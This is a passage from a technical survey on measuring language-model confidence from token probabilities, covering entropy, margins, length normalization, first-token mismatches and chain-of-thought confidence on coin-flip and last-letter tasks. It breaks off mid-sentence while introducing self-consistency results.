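When an interface returns only the top 20 tokens, researchers also have to decide how to score answers missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives each missing option an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the probability of the least likely option on the list. Suppose " yes" is on the list at 0.01, " no" is missing, and 0.02 is left over. The rule gives " no" 0.01, so renormalizing produces an even split that is entirely due to the rule. If no option is on the list, the method assigns them all equal probabilities, which can't be distinguished from real indecision.

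### Margin and entropy

The margin is the difference between the two highest token probabilities, $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$, which is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 here. It compares tokens, so it can mislead when one answer has several spellings. If " yes" has probability 0.45 and " Yes" has 0.40, the margin is only 0.05, although the answer "yes" has a total probability of at least 0.85. Comparing the answers' total probabilities avoids this problem and gives 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 in the main example.

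Some studies take the difference between log-probabilities instead. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* to measure how firmly a model prefers its own answer to one that a user suggests. For " yes" and " no", the difference is ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. This equals the difference between the two logits, so the rest of the vocabulary has no effect on it. It also separates cases close to certainty. If two tokens share all the probability, raising the more likely one from 0.999 to 0.9999 barely changes the margin but raises the log difference from 6.9 to 9.2. The meaning of "logit gap" needs checking in each paper, because *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) uses the term for the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth.

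Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the renormalized answers it is

$$H=-\sum_{a\in A} q(a \mid x)\log_2 q(a \mid x)$$

With two answers, $H$ is 0 bits if one has all the probability and 1 bit if they are equally probable. It changes slowly near an even split. When the more probable answer has probability 0.59, $H$ is 0.98 bits; at 0.75 it is 0.81, and at 0.95 it is 0.29. $H$ doesn't show which answer is more probable. The entropy and the larger renormalized probability always rank yes/no questions in the same order of confidence, so choosing between them changes only the scale.

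We can also compute entropy over the whole vocabulary, but then it depends heavily on the unlikely tokens. If the remaining 0.15 were all on one token, the entropy would be 2.0 bits. If it were spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy would be 3.5 bits, even though the probabilities for "yes" and "no" would be the same.

### Answers with several tokens

A coin-flip answer usually fits in one token, but a last-letter answer may need several. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) includes "aaaa", "eioy" and "yaah" among its example answers. The probability $P(a \mid x)$ of an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is the product of its token probabilities.

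The length-normalized score, which *Inside-Out* (2025) and *LUMOS* (2026) both use, is the geometric mean of the factors:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x)=P(a \mid x)^{1/n}=\exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose three models are equally likely to write "yaah" but split it differently:

| Tokens | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
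| yaah | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| ya, ah | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| y, a, a, h | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.9 |

The product is the same for all three models, but the length-normalized score makes the third look much more confident. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing the log-probability by the number of bytes instead. "yaah" has four bytes in every model, so all three would score 0.9.

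*MARS* (2024) points out that length-normalized scores do not form a probability distribution. If a model is evenly split between two four-token answers, the token probabilities of each answer multiply to 0.5. Each answer then has a length-normalized score of 0.84, and the two scores add up to 1.68. A score of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that the model would write that answer 84% of the time.

The product of the token probabilities falls with length because no factor can exceed 1. At 0.9 per letter, a two-letter answer has a probability of 0.81, a four-letter answer 0.66 and a ten-letter answer 0.35. This fall is correct if we want the probability that the model writes the whole answer, since a longer answer has more letters at which the model could write something else. But it favors shorter answers when we compare answers of different lengths. Averaging log-probabilities per token can instead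 favor longer ones. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens late in a response tend to have higher log-probabilities, which raises the average for longer responses.

Part of the problem with multiplying token probabilities is that the product leaves out the end of the answer. In the four-token model above, "yaa" has a probability of 0.73, more than "yaah", because every output that starts with "yaah" also starts with "yaa". We can fix this by including the probability of the token that ends the answer, such as a full stop or an end-of-turn marker. If the model stops after "yaa" with probability 0.05 and after "yaah" with probability 0.98, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.036 and 0.643. This matters on the letter task because models often write the wrong number of letters.

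Each factor is also conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose we supply "yaah" to a model that gives "y" a probability of 0.02 and each later letter 0.97. The 0.97 for "h" applies only after "yaa", which this model would rarely write. The product is 0.018, but the length-normalized score is 0.37, about twenty times as high. To find the probability that the second letter is "a" whatever the first one is, we would have to average the probability of "a" after each plausible first letter, weighted by the probability of that first letter.

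An answer score computed after a chain of thought also depends on that chain. Multiplying the score by the probabilities of the chain's tokens would not help much, because the product shrinks as the response gets longer and most of those tokens have little to do with the answer (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*).

Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of every way of splitting it into tokens. "yaah" has eight possible splits if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that using only the standard split usually changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%, though the gap was larger for text with long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) and *Decoding-Free Sampling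 Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) also found that the standard split holds most of the probability. Last-letter answers are not ordinary words, and a model that has just listed letters may write the answer one letter at a time, so all eight splits are worth scoring on a few examples.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, extended the margin to answers with several tokens by averaging it:

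$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t})-p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the two most likely tokens at position $t$ of the answer, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. For the answer "60", split into the tokens "6" and "0", they average the margins of the two tokens. They used $\Delta$ to choose among outputs with and without chains of thought. Using only the top token's probability worked slightly worse, and they considered entropy inaccurate because vocabularies are large and software often truncates them.

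Averaging the margins can hide one doubtful letter. Margins of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02 average 0.74, even though the top two candidates for the last letter are almost equally likely and one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. The formula also ignores which token is in the answer. This doesn't matter for greedy output, where the chosen token is always the most likely one, but if we supply an answer the model would not have written, $\Delta$ measures the model's confidence in other tokens.

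### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading the first token is quick, but the model may go on to write a different answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the option each model chose in its full reply. On MMLU, the two differed for 9.0% of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% with Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens. On opinion questions, which it often refused to answer, the mismatch reached 66.2%. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text.

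Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, separate two causes. The model may start with something other than an option, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may start with a token that only looks like an option, as in "A possible answer could be C". A coin reply that starts "No one flipped it twice, so" has the same problem. Their remedy was to start the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, this changed how often the likeliest token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter:

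| Model | Without the opening (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 |

Choosing the most likely option letter gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 63.1% without the opening and 68.4% with it. The letters' probabilities carried information about the answer even when the model was about to write something else.

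By 2026, the mismatch between the likeliest answer and the written one was small when the answer was a single letter. Yao and colleagues asked 13 versions of open-weight models for a letter, read the probabilities after "Answer:", and then let each model continue from the same position. The models wrote the likeliest letter at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

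Even without such an opening, the first token's probability can be a poor measure of confidence in the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its usual opening token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems. Its accuracy hardly changed when the experimenters forced it to start with less likely tokens, so the 0.995 reflected its confidence in how to start the reply rather than in the answer.

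Answers with several tokens remain a problem even when the model starts answering immediately. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), an intervention on questions that models had got wrong produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of cases, but the whole answer was right in only 31% to 38%.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for numerical ratings and compared each written rating with the most probable one. The two ratings matched on 95% to 99% of items for Qwen3-8B, depending on the question, but on as few as 58% for OLMo-3-7B. Small differences between the prompts may explain some of the mismatches. Greedy decoding also causes mismatches because it chooses one token at a time and can miss the most probable complete answer.

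Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer on last-letter tasks. Suppose a model gives "y" a probability of 0.55 and "n" 0.45 as the first letter. After "y", it is evenly split between "yaah" and "yahh", so each has a probability of 0.275. After "n", it writes "naah" 90% of the time, so "naah" has a probability of 0.405. Greedy decoding picks "y" first, so it ends with one of the 0.275 answers instead of "naah".

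## What the probabilities look like on the two tasks

Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, recorded the probability of each token that four open-weight models wrote on the coin task, the letter task and several other reasoning tasks. When the models answered directly, the probability was high for the words "The answer is" and dropped sharply at the answer. When they wrote a chain of thought first, the probabilities rose and fell during the chain but were high at the answer. An expanded study, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, again found that chains concentrate the probability at the answer, and also found that right answers had lower entropy than wrong ones.

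### How the two studies worked

| | Yang and colleagues (December 2024) | *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B), Llama 2 13B | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B), Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Llama 3.2 3B |
| Questions | 50 drawn at random from each dataset | Each dataset's whole test set |
| Prompt | Four solved examples | Four solved examples |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 300 tokens | Greedy, at most 300 tokens |

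The direct-answer examples were single sentences, such as "The answer is yes." The chain-of-thought examples were worked solutions like those of Wei and colleagues, ending in "So the answer is yes." The worked solutions for the last-letter task included the joined string in quotation marks before repeating it as the answer.

With greedy decoding, a low value means that the probability was spread over several candidates, never that the model picked an unlikely word.

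Both studies plot the results for the two tasks without printing the values, so readers can tell the direction of an effect but not its size. The appendices contain curves for each task, and the trends were the same across model sizes and families. The probability plots in the enlarged study cover the same four models as the earlier study. One of these, Llama 2 13B, is not among the six models that the enlarged study lists. The plots therefore add little evidence about the Llama 3 models.

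### Probabilities along the way

Yang and colleagues give average token probabilities for only one dataset, the school maths problems of GSM8K. The average was about 0.95 with direct answers and 0.85 with chains of thought. The two averages cover different kinds of text, so the lower one doesn't show that reasoning reduced the models' confidence. A direct reply such as "The answer is 29" mostly repeats wording from the examples, which keeps the average high even when the number itself has a low probability. A chain has many more places where the phrasing could vary, which lowers the average.

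Comparing the chain with the answer token alone is fairer. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes this comparison on GSM8K, using entropy. When the model had to answer immediately, the entropy at the answer was about as high as for the next token of Wikipedia text. The average entropy along the reasoning was roughly a tenth of that. A typical token in a chain is therefore easier to predict than a direct answer to a hard question.

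### Which tokens had low probability

To find the unlikely tokens, Yang and colleagues compared each token's probability with those of its neighbours, kept the third of positions with the largest differences, and counted which tokens turned up most often. These were the top ones on the two tasks:

| Task | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Coin | full stop, "coin", "pped", "the", "number", "an", "is", "f", "odd", "So" |
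| Letters | quotation marks, full stop, "is", "last", "The", "So", "the", "aten" |

Most of the low-probability tokens are punctuation and small connecting words. Yang and colleagues suggest that such words have many substitutes, which lowers the probability of each one. After a full stop, the model might write "So", "Therefore" or "The" and go on to the same conclusion, so a low probability there reflects a choice of wording.

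"Odd" is different because its only real alternative in that position is "even", and the choice between them decides the answer. The preceding word, "an", fits both, so it doesn't indicate which will follow. A probability split between "odd" and "even" therefore reflects uncertainty about the state of the coin.

The list is weaker evidence for this than it looks. "Pped" is presumably the end of "flipped" and "aten" the middle of "concatenating", and once either word has begun, there are few plausible ways to continue it. These tokens probably made the list because they were much more likely than their neighbors, which also produces a large difference. The same could be true of "number", which nearly always follows "odd" or "even" in these chains. The list therefore shows only that a token's probability differed from its neighbors', and the curves are needed to show whether it was low. The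 counts also favor common tokens. No single letter appears in the letter list, but the letters change with every question, so none could build up a high count.

Later work on longer chains also found that uncertainty about the next token can concern either wording or substance. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that a minority of tokens in a chain have high entropy and calls them "forking tokens", because the reasoning can branch there. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts of mathematical expressions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) objects that entropy can also be high when the candidates mean nearly the same thing, as with "company" and "company's". The paper instead replaces the token, lets the model continue, and checks whether the outcome changes. On a coin chain, replacing "So" with "Therefore" should not change the answer, while replacing "odd" with "even" should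 usually reverse it.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty within a single next-token distribution. They sort the vocabulary into connecting and formatting tokens on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If the first group has total probability $s$, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

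$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about which group comes next, $H^{S}$ the uncertainty about which connecting token, and $H^{C}$ the uncertainty about which content token. Nearly all the entropy just before "odd" should come from $H^{C}$, while much of the entropy after a full stop should come from $H_b(s)$ and $H^{S}$. Ranking positions by total entropy can therefore put the wrong one first. In a constructed example, a sentence boundary has higher total entropy than a point in the middle of a calculation, although its content entropy is only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.34 nats for the point in the calculation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

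On maths problems, connecting words made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in models with extra mathematical training or training on another model's reasoning. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, they made up at most 3%. Connecting words are not always interchangeable, because Papamichalis and Ruane found that in one reasoning model the choice of connecting word carried information about the first content token after it. For example, a model that writes "Wait" is likely to continue differently from one that writes "So".

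*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the studies of these tokens and finds no agreement on whether high entropy marks real forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty. The question is easier to settle on the coin task than elsewhere, because only a few words in the chain (the number of flips, "odd" or "even", "heads" or "tails") can change the answer.

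### Probabilities at the answer

Yang and colleagues examined the end of the reply in two ways. They first collected the probabilities of the tokens in "the answer is …" and drew a smoothed histogram, called a kernel density estimate:

$$D(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-(p-p_i)^2/2h^2}}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

A kernel density estimate puts a small bell curve of width $h$ on each of the $n$ observed probabilities $p_i$ and averages the curves. The probabilities were higher and closer together with chains of thought than with direct answers.

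The plots combine the words "the answer is" with the answer, so they don't show which token caused the spread. The curves of individual tokens suggest that it was the answer, since the direct probabilities dropped there. The smoothing also has an error at the top of the scale. Half of the bell curve for a probability of 1 lies above 1, and the plots cut that half off. Values near 1 therefore look less concentrated than they are, which affects the chain curves most.

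For a cleaner measure, the researchers computed the entropy over the possible answers on tasks where each answer is one token. On the coin task, the two most likely tokens at the answer were "yes" and "no". They renormalized these two probabilities and computed the entropy, which was lower after chains than with direct answers, so the chains moved the models away from an even split. They couldn't do this on the letter task because its answers take several tokens and there are too many to list.

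*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* also reports accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Direct (%) | With chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 45.8 | 100 |
| Letters | 0 | 45.0 |

The coin figures fit the entropy result, since a model that is only guessing should be close to an even split and one that is always right should be close to certain. On the letter task, more than half of the chains ended in a wrong string. If Llama 3.1 8B is as sure at the end of a letter chain as the plotted models were, it must often be sure of a wrong answer.

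Right answers had lower entropy than wrong ones, which suggests that entropy can discriminate between them, but the gap may partly reflect the difference between prompts. Suppose every direct coin answer had an entropy of 0.9 bits and every answer after a chain had 0.1 bits (invented values). Entropy would then be useless for telling which direct answers were right. Yet with the accuracies above, pooling the two prompts would give an average of 0.35 bits for right answers and 0.9 for wrong ones, because all the wrong answers would be direct. It is more useful to compare right and wrong answers to the same prompt, but Llama 3.1 8B has no wrong answers to compare on coins with chains.

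Neither study measures calibration, which would require checking the accuracy at each level of confidence. Lower entropy shows only that a model favours one answer more strongly. Suppose the direct coin-flip answers had an average probability of 0.80, or about 0.72 bits of entropy, and the answers after a chain of thought had 0.99, or 0.08 bits. The plots would show the reported pattern, but the direct answers would be badly overconfident, since only 45.8% of them were correct.

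In the first study, Yang and colleagues mistakenly describe the coin task as one about probabilistic outcomes. The task is a parity puzzle with no randomness, so near-certainty is right once the model has counted the flips correctly. For a fair toss, the right probability would be 0.5 for each side. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested random coin flips and found that versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek gave one outcome a probability of about 1.0, and still more than 0.99 when the prompt specified a random choice.

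### Choosing an answer by its confidence

If a model is more confident in its answer after a chain of thought, that confidence could help identify the outputs that contain one. Wang and Zhou tried this in their CoT-decoding experiments in early 2024. They gave Google's PaLM-2 Large the coin question with no examples and no request to reason. They took the ten most likely first tokens, let the model continue greedily from each, and kept the output whose answer had the highest confidence. Plain greedy decoding usually gave a direct answer, but some of the other paths contained a chain of thought.

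For most tasks, their confidence score was the average margin over the answer's tokens. For the coin-flip task, they added "So the answer is" and took the difference between the total probability of "yes" and "true" and the total probability of "no" and "false". This worked slightly better because the model sometimes gave a confident reply that was not one of the options, such as "We don't know".

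| Possible flips | Greedy (%) | CoT-decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 94 |
| 3 | 53 | 57 |
| 4 | 48 | 55 |

Each row is based on 100 questions. The gain with two possible flips is far too large to be chance. The other two gains could be chance, since the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 50% is about 7 points if we treat them as separate samples.

On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the outputs with the highest confidence contained a reasoning chain. Choosing those outputs raised accuracy from 44% to 72%, while choosing among the ten outputs by the probability of their whole text lowered it to 37%. Finding a chain is enough when the model usually reasons correctly, as PaLM-2 did with two coin flips. With three or four flips, it still wrote out the steps but often got the coin's state wrong, and choosing by confidence did not reliably avoid those chains.

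Two of the chosen outputs show how this happens. In one, only the last of three people flipped the coin. The model listed all three actions correctly but concluded that the coin was still heads up. In the other, two of four people flipped the coin, and the model said that the number of flips was odd. Each wrong answer came from the path with the highest confidence of the ten.

### Whether the probabilities rise or fall

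In *Token Signature*, Liu, Xu and Li (2025) use the change in token probabilities during decoding to predict whether chain of thought will help on a task. They give the model only the question, decode greedily, and compute the Spearman correlation between token probability and position over the first 50 tokens. The correlation ranges from −1, if the probabilities fall at every step, to 1, if they rise at every step. If it is positive, they predict that chain of thought will raise accuracy.

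They tested two versions on four open-weight models and a range of benchmarks. The first version averaged the correlations of individual questions and predicted correctly in 69.6% of cases. The second averaged the probabilities at each position, then computed a single correlation, and predicted correctly in 89.2%. The probabilities tended to rise on GSM8K and MultiArith, two sets of maths problems where chains help a lot, and fell on PIQA and SIQA, two sets of common-sense questions where chains hardly help.

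For Llama 3.2 3B, chains significantly raised accuracy on 5 of 14 benchmarks, so a baseline that always predicted "no gain" would have been right 64% of the time. The two versions scored 78.6% and 92.9% on that model. The second is clearly better than the baseline, but with only 14 benchmarks, each one changes the score by about 7 points.

The benchmarks don't include coins or letters. Chains help so much on both tasks that the method ought to find a rising trend, and the curves from Yang and colleagues, which settle at a high level near the end, also suggest one. But the comparison is loose because the 50 tokens covered only about 28% of a typical reply in Liu and colleagues' experiments, while a whole short coin chain is about 50 tokens long. On coins, the correlation would therefore include the answer and the sentence before it, so it could be positive just because the ending is predictable.

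### Less uncertainty or copying

Yang and colleagues interpret the high probability at the end of a chain as a sign that the chain has reduced the model's uncertainty about the coin. But by then the chain has usually stated the conclusion, so the model may only be repeating it. In that case, the last token would have a probability near 1 even if the conclusion were wrong.

The example chains make copying easy. In the last-letter task, the joined string appears in quotation marks just before "So the answer is", and the answer repeats it. In the coin-flip task, the model only has to turn "tails" into "no". Both readings can be true of the same chain, since a model may resolve real uncertainty when it writes "odd" and then copy the result.

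Editing the chain would show how much of the final probability comes from copying. Take this chain for the coin question with Ana, Ben, Clara and Dev:

> Ana, Clara and Dev flipped the coin. That makes three flips, an odd number, so the coin now shows tails.

On the coin-flip task, we could change "tails" to "heads", add "So the answer is", and read the next-token probabilities. "Yes" should be almost certain if the model is copying, but "no" should keep a sizeable share of the probability if the model still takes the flips into account. On the last-letter task, we could change the quoted "yaah" to "yahh" and leave the list of four letters unchanged.

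We can also compare chains that the model got right with chains that it got wrong. Let $s(\hat y \mid x)$ be the confidence in an answer $\hat y$ without a chain and $s(\hat y \mid x,r)$ the confidence after a chain $r$. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, define the change as

$$\Delta s = s(\hat y \mid x,r)-s(\hat y \mid x)$$

$\Delta s$ should be larger for right answers than for wrong ones if the chain mainly resolves uncertainty about the problem, and about the same for both if the model is copying.

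Welch and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images, and their results favor copying. Confidence in the answer's tokens rose after reasoning even when the answer was wrong. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4% but made its answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prediction rejection ratio, which measures this separation and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, fell from 0.432 to 0.219. In the version of the model trained to reason, accuracy was 80.3% and the ratio was 0.011, so the probabilities were almost useless for spotting errors.

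Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. Confidence was higher when the chain mentioned the answer more often, including among wrong answers. To test whether the mentions themselves mattered, Welch and colleagues replaced each one with a mask and scored the same answer again. They did this on 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images:

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
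|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 |
| Chain | 0.141 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the ranking quality lost by adding the chain. Masking the same number of random tokens restored much less, so the gain was not just due to damaging the chain. This is strong evidence that copying inflates confidence, although it comes from short-answer questions about pictures. On MathVista, masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, possibly because it removed steps that the calculation needed.

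The same experiment would work well on the letter task. With "yaah" masked, the chain would still list "y", "a", "a" and "h", and the probability of "yaah" would show how sure the model is of joining them. The coin task would need a different mask, because the chain doesn't normally contain the answer "yes" or "no". We would have to mask "heads" or "tails", and perhaps also "odd" or "even", since either one is enough to work out the answer.

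There is some evidence of copying in text-only models too. Papamichalis and Ruane shortened chains for maths problems, gave the remaining text back to the model and asked for the answer. A quarter to a half of the accuracy came from places in the chain where the answer was already stated. The study measured accuracy rather than confidence, but it shows that the models rely on stated answers when the text contains them.

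A reading taken where the model first works out its answer should be less affected. In one of Wang and Zhou's examples, about a woman's earnings from selling eggs, most of the outputs with reasoning gave the final sum only once, at the end of the calculation. Four of these had the right sum, with margins of 0.994, 0.911, 0.584 and 0.999. Two had mistakes in the calculation, with margins of 0.561 and 0.424. The wrong calculations had the lowest margins, though this is only one question. On the letter task, the equivalent place to take the reading is just inside the quotation marks, where the model first joins the letters.

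## Confidence after one chain and confidence over all chains

A probability read at the end of a chain is conditional on that whole chain. If a model has just written "an odd number, so the coin now shows tails", a 0.99 for "no" means that "no" nearly always follows that text. The model might have written a different chain for the same question and ended at "yes", and the 0.99 doesn't measure how likely that was. To account for this, we have to average the probability of "no" over the chains the model could have written.

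### Averaging over chains

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ a chain and $a$ an answer. By the product rule, the model writes $r$ and then $a$ with probability $p(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x,r)$. Many different chains can lead to the same answer, and the model writes only one of them on each run, so we add up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{all}}(a \mid x)=\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x,r)$$

This is the answer probability over all chains. Here $p(r \mid x)$ is the product of the chain's token probabilities, and $P(a \mid x,r)$ is the answer probability given one chain, which we read after "So the answer is". A single reading therefore gives only the second factor of one term in the sum.

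The sum has too many terms to compute. With just two plausible tokens at each of 50 positions, there are already about $10^{15}$ chains. Sampling gets around this. If the model draws $m$ chains at random according to its own probabilities, likelier chains turn up more often, so a plain average of the readings estimates the sum:

$$P_{\text{all}}(a \mid x)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(a \mid x,r_i)$$

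Here are invented readings from five chains for one coin question:

| Chain | "no" | "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.204 |

Someone who ran the model once would see 0.99 for "no" or 0.98 for "yes", and never anything near the average of 0.80. Counting the final answers gives four out of five, almost the same result as averaging. Averaging is slightly more precise because it uses the probability at the end of each chain instead of one random draw from it, but the gain is small when every reading is close to 0 or 1. Five chains are too few for either method, since the standard error is about 0.17. It takes 100 chains to bring it down to 0.04.

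The estimate also depends on the sampling settings, as it does when we sample answers from a closed model. Greedy decoding produces the same chain every time, so repeating it adds no information.

Neither of these probabilities is the one we get by asking for a direct answer. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) writes out the same sum and gives it its own symbol to distinguish it from the result of querying the model directly. The two can differ because a direct answer follows text with no chain in it. They would be equal if the direct answer came from the same process with the chain hidden. Llama 3.1 8B solved every coin question with a chain but fewer than half directly, so it must often have given a higher probability to one answer directly and to the other after reasoning.

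### How step errors lead to confident wrong answers

Suppose a model tracks the coin person by person and writes down its state each time. At one step it gives the correct state a probability of 0.95, but sampling picks the wrong one. The later steps start from that wrong state, so even if they contain no further mistakes, the model can end up giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.99.

The earlier formula for coin accuracy shows how often this happens, and we can derive it one step at a time. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $c_n$ the chance that the written state is right after $n$ steps. The state is right if it was right before and the new step is correct, or if it was wrong before and the new step contains an error:

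$$c_n=(1-e)\,c_{n-1}+e\,(1-c_{n-1})$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $c_n-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(c_{n-1}-\tfrac12)$. The starting state is given in the question, so $c_0=1$, and therefore

$$c_n=\frac{1+(1-2e)^n}{2}$$

On the letter task every letter has to be right, which has probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 5% per step, the two formulas give:

| Steps | Coin answer right | Letter answer right |
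|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.358 |
| 50 | 0.503 | 0.077 |

At four steps, the coin answer's probability of being right is 0.0135 higher than the last-letter answer's. This difference is the probability of making exactly two or four errors, which cancel out in the coin task. If every four-step coin chain assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer it reached, any single chain will show 0.99 confidence even though only 82.8% of the chains are right. Averaging over chains gives the right answer a probability of 0.82, close to the true success rate.

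The formulas assume that the error rate is the same at every step and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. On the coin task, they assume that a wrong step always writes the opposite state and that the model converts the last state into the matching answer. On the letter task, they assume that the model writes the right number of letters, never repairs a wrong one and joins the letters without mistakes. The coin formula also assumes that the chain follows the coin from person to person, but the example chains of Wei and colleagues count the flips. A count that is off by one reverses the answer and a count that is off by two doesn't change it, so $n$ no longer corresponds to the number of people.

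*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) describes a more general version in which each step has a matrix of probabilities for moving between states. Multiplying the matrices gives the probabilities for the whole chain. For the coin, the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong states is $1-2e$ after one step and $(1-2e)^n$ after $n$ steps, or 0.656 in the four-step example. The number of samples needed to identify the most likely outcome grows in proportion to one over the square of this gap. At twenty steps the gap is 0.12, so a vote would need about 29 times as many sampled chains as at four steps to be equally reliable.

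Independence is probably the weakest assumption. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, by You, Xue and colleagues, reports that early errors often spread through a chain and can also mislead a model checking the later steps. Their method judges each step using only premises that have already passed the check.

Dependence between errors affects the two tasks differently. Suppose the error rate is 5% until the first mistake and 50% after it, because the model has lost its place in the list of names. The probability of a correct four-letter answer stays at 0.815, since one wrong letter already makes the whole answer wrong. Accuracy on the coin task rises from 0.828 to 0.886 because a model that is guessing the coin's state is right half the time, so a good score on coins is weak evidence that the steps were right.

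In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues estimate confidence with a hidden Markov model, which treats the correctness of each step as an unseen variable that depends on that of the previous step. The observed data are the steps' confidence scores. An algorithm passes forwards and backwards through the chain to compute the probability that each step is right, given all the scores, and from these probabilities it derives a confidence in the final answer. One doubtful early step lowers the estimate for every later step, even if those steps look certain on their own. On two sets of maths problems, this method cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by 76% compared with the best simple rule. Using the estimates to decide when the language model should reconsider raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but doubled the number of tokens.

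A simplified version shows what this could add on the coin task. If step $i$ has its own error rate $e_i$, the coin formula becomes

$$c_n=\frac12\left(1+\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-2e_i)\right)$$

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and the token for the coin's state has a low probability in half of the wrong steps but only 5% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, a step with a low probability is wrong 34% of the time and any other step 2.7% of the time. A four-step chain with one low-probability step then has a 63% chance of ending at the right answer, though the final token might still have a probability of 0.99. A hidden Markov model gives sensible results here only if its hidden variable is whether the written state of the coin is right, because a second error makes a wrong state right again.

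Knowing the correct answer can also help locate errors. Kim and colleagues label each step "true" or "false" by searching for the combination of labels that, together with the correct answer, has the highest probability under the language model. On a set of synthetic logic problems, this labeled 91% to 96% of steps correctly, compared with 38% to 69% for methods that prompted the model to check its steps. The correct answer would help less on coin-flip problems, because half of the possible combinations of right and wrong steps lead to it.

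### When every chain makes the same mistake

The errors so far have come from random sampling. Another chain for the same question would probably go wrong somewhere else or not at all, so averaging over chains shows the risk of error. But if a model misreads the same name in every chain, all its chains agree on the wrong answer, and the answer probability over all chains is as misleading as the probability after one chain.

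Results from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, suggest that many errors on the two tasks are of this shared kind. Their method, self-consistency, samples several chains and takes the most frequent answer. They describe it as marginalizing over the chains, which is the sum above with votes in place of probabilities. They used 40 chains per question and tested four-person coin questions and four-letter answers, after giving the models examples of length two:

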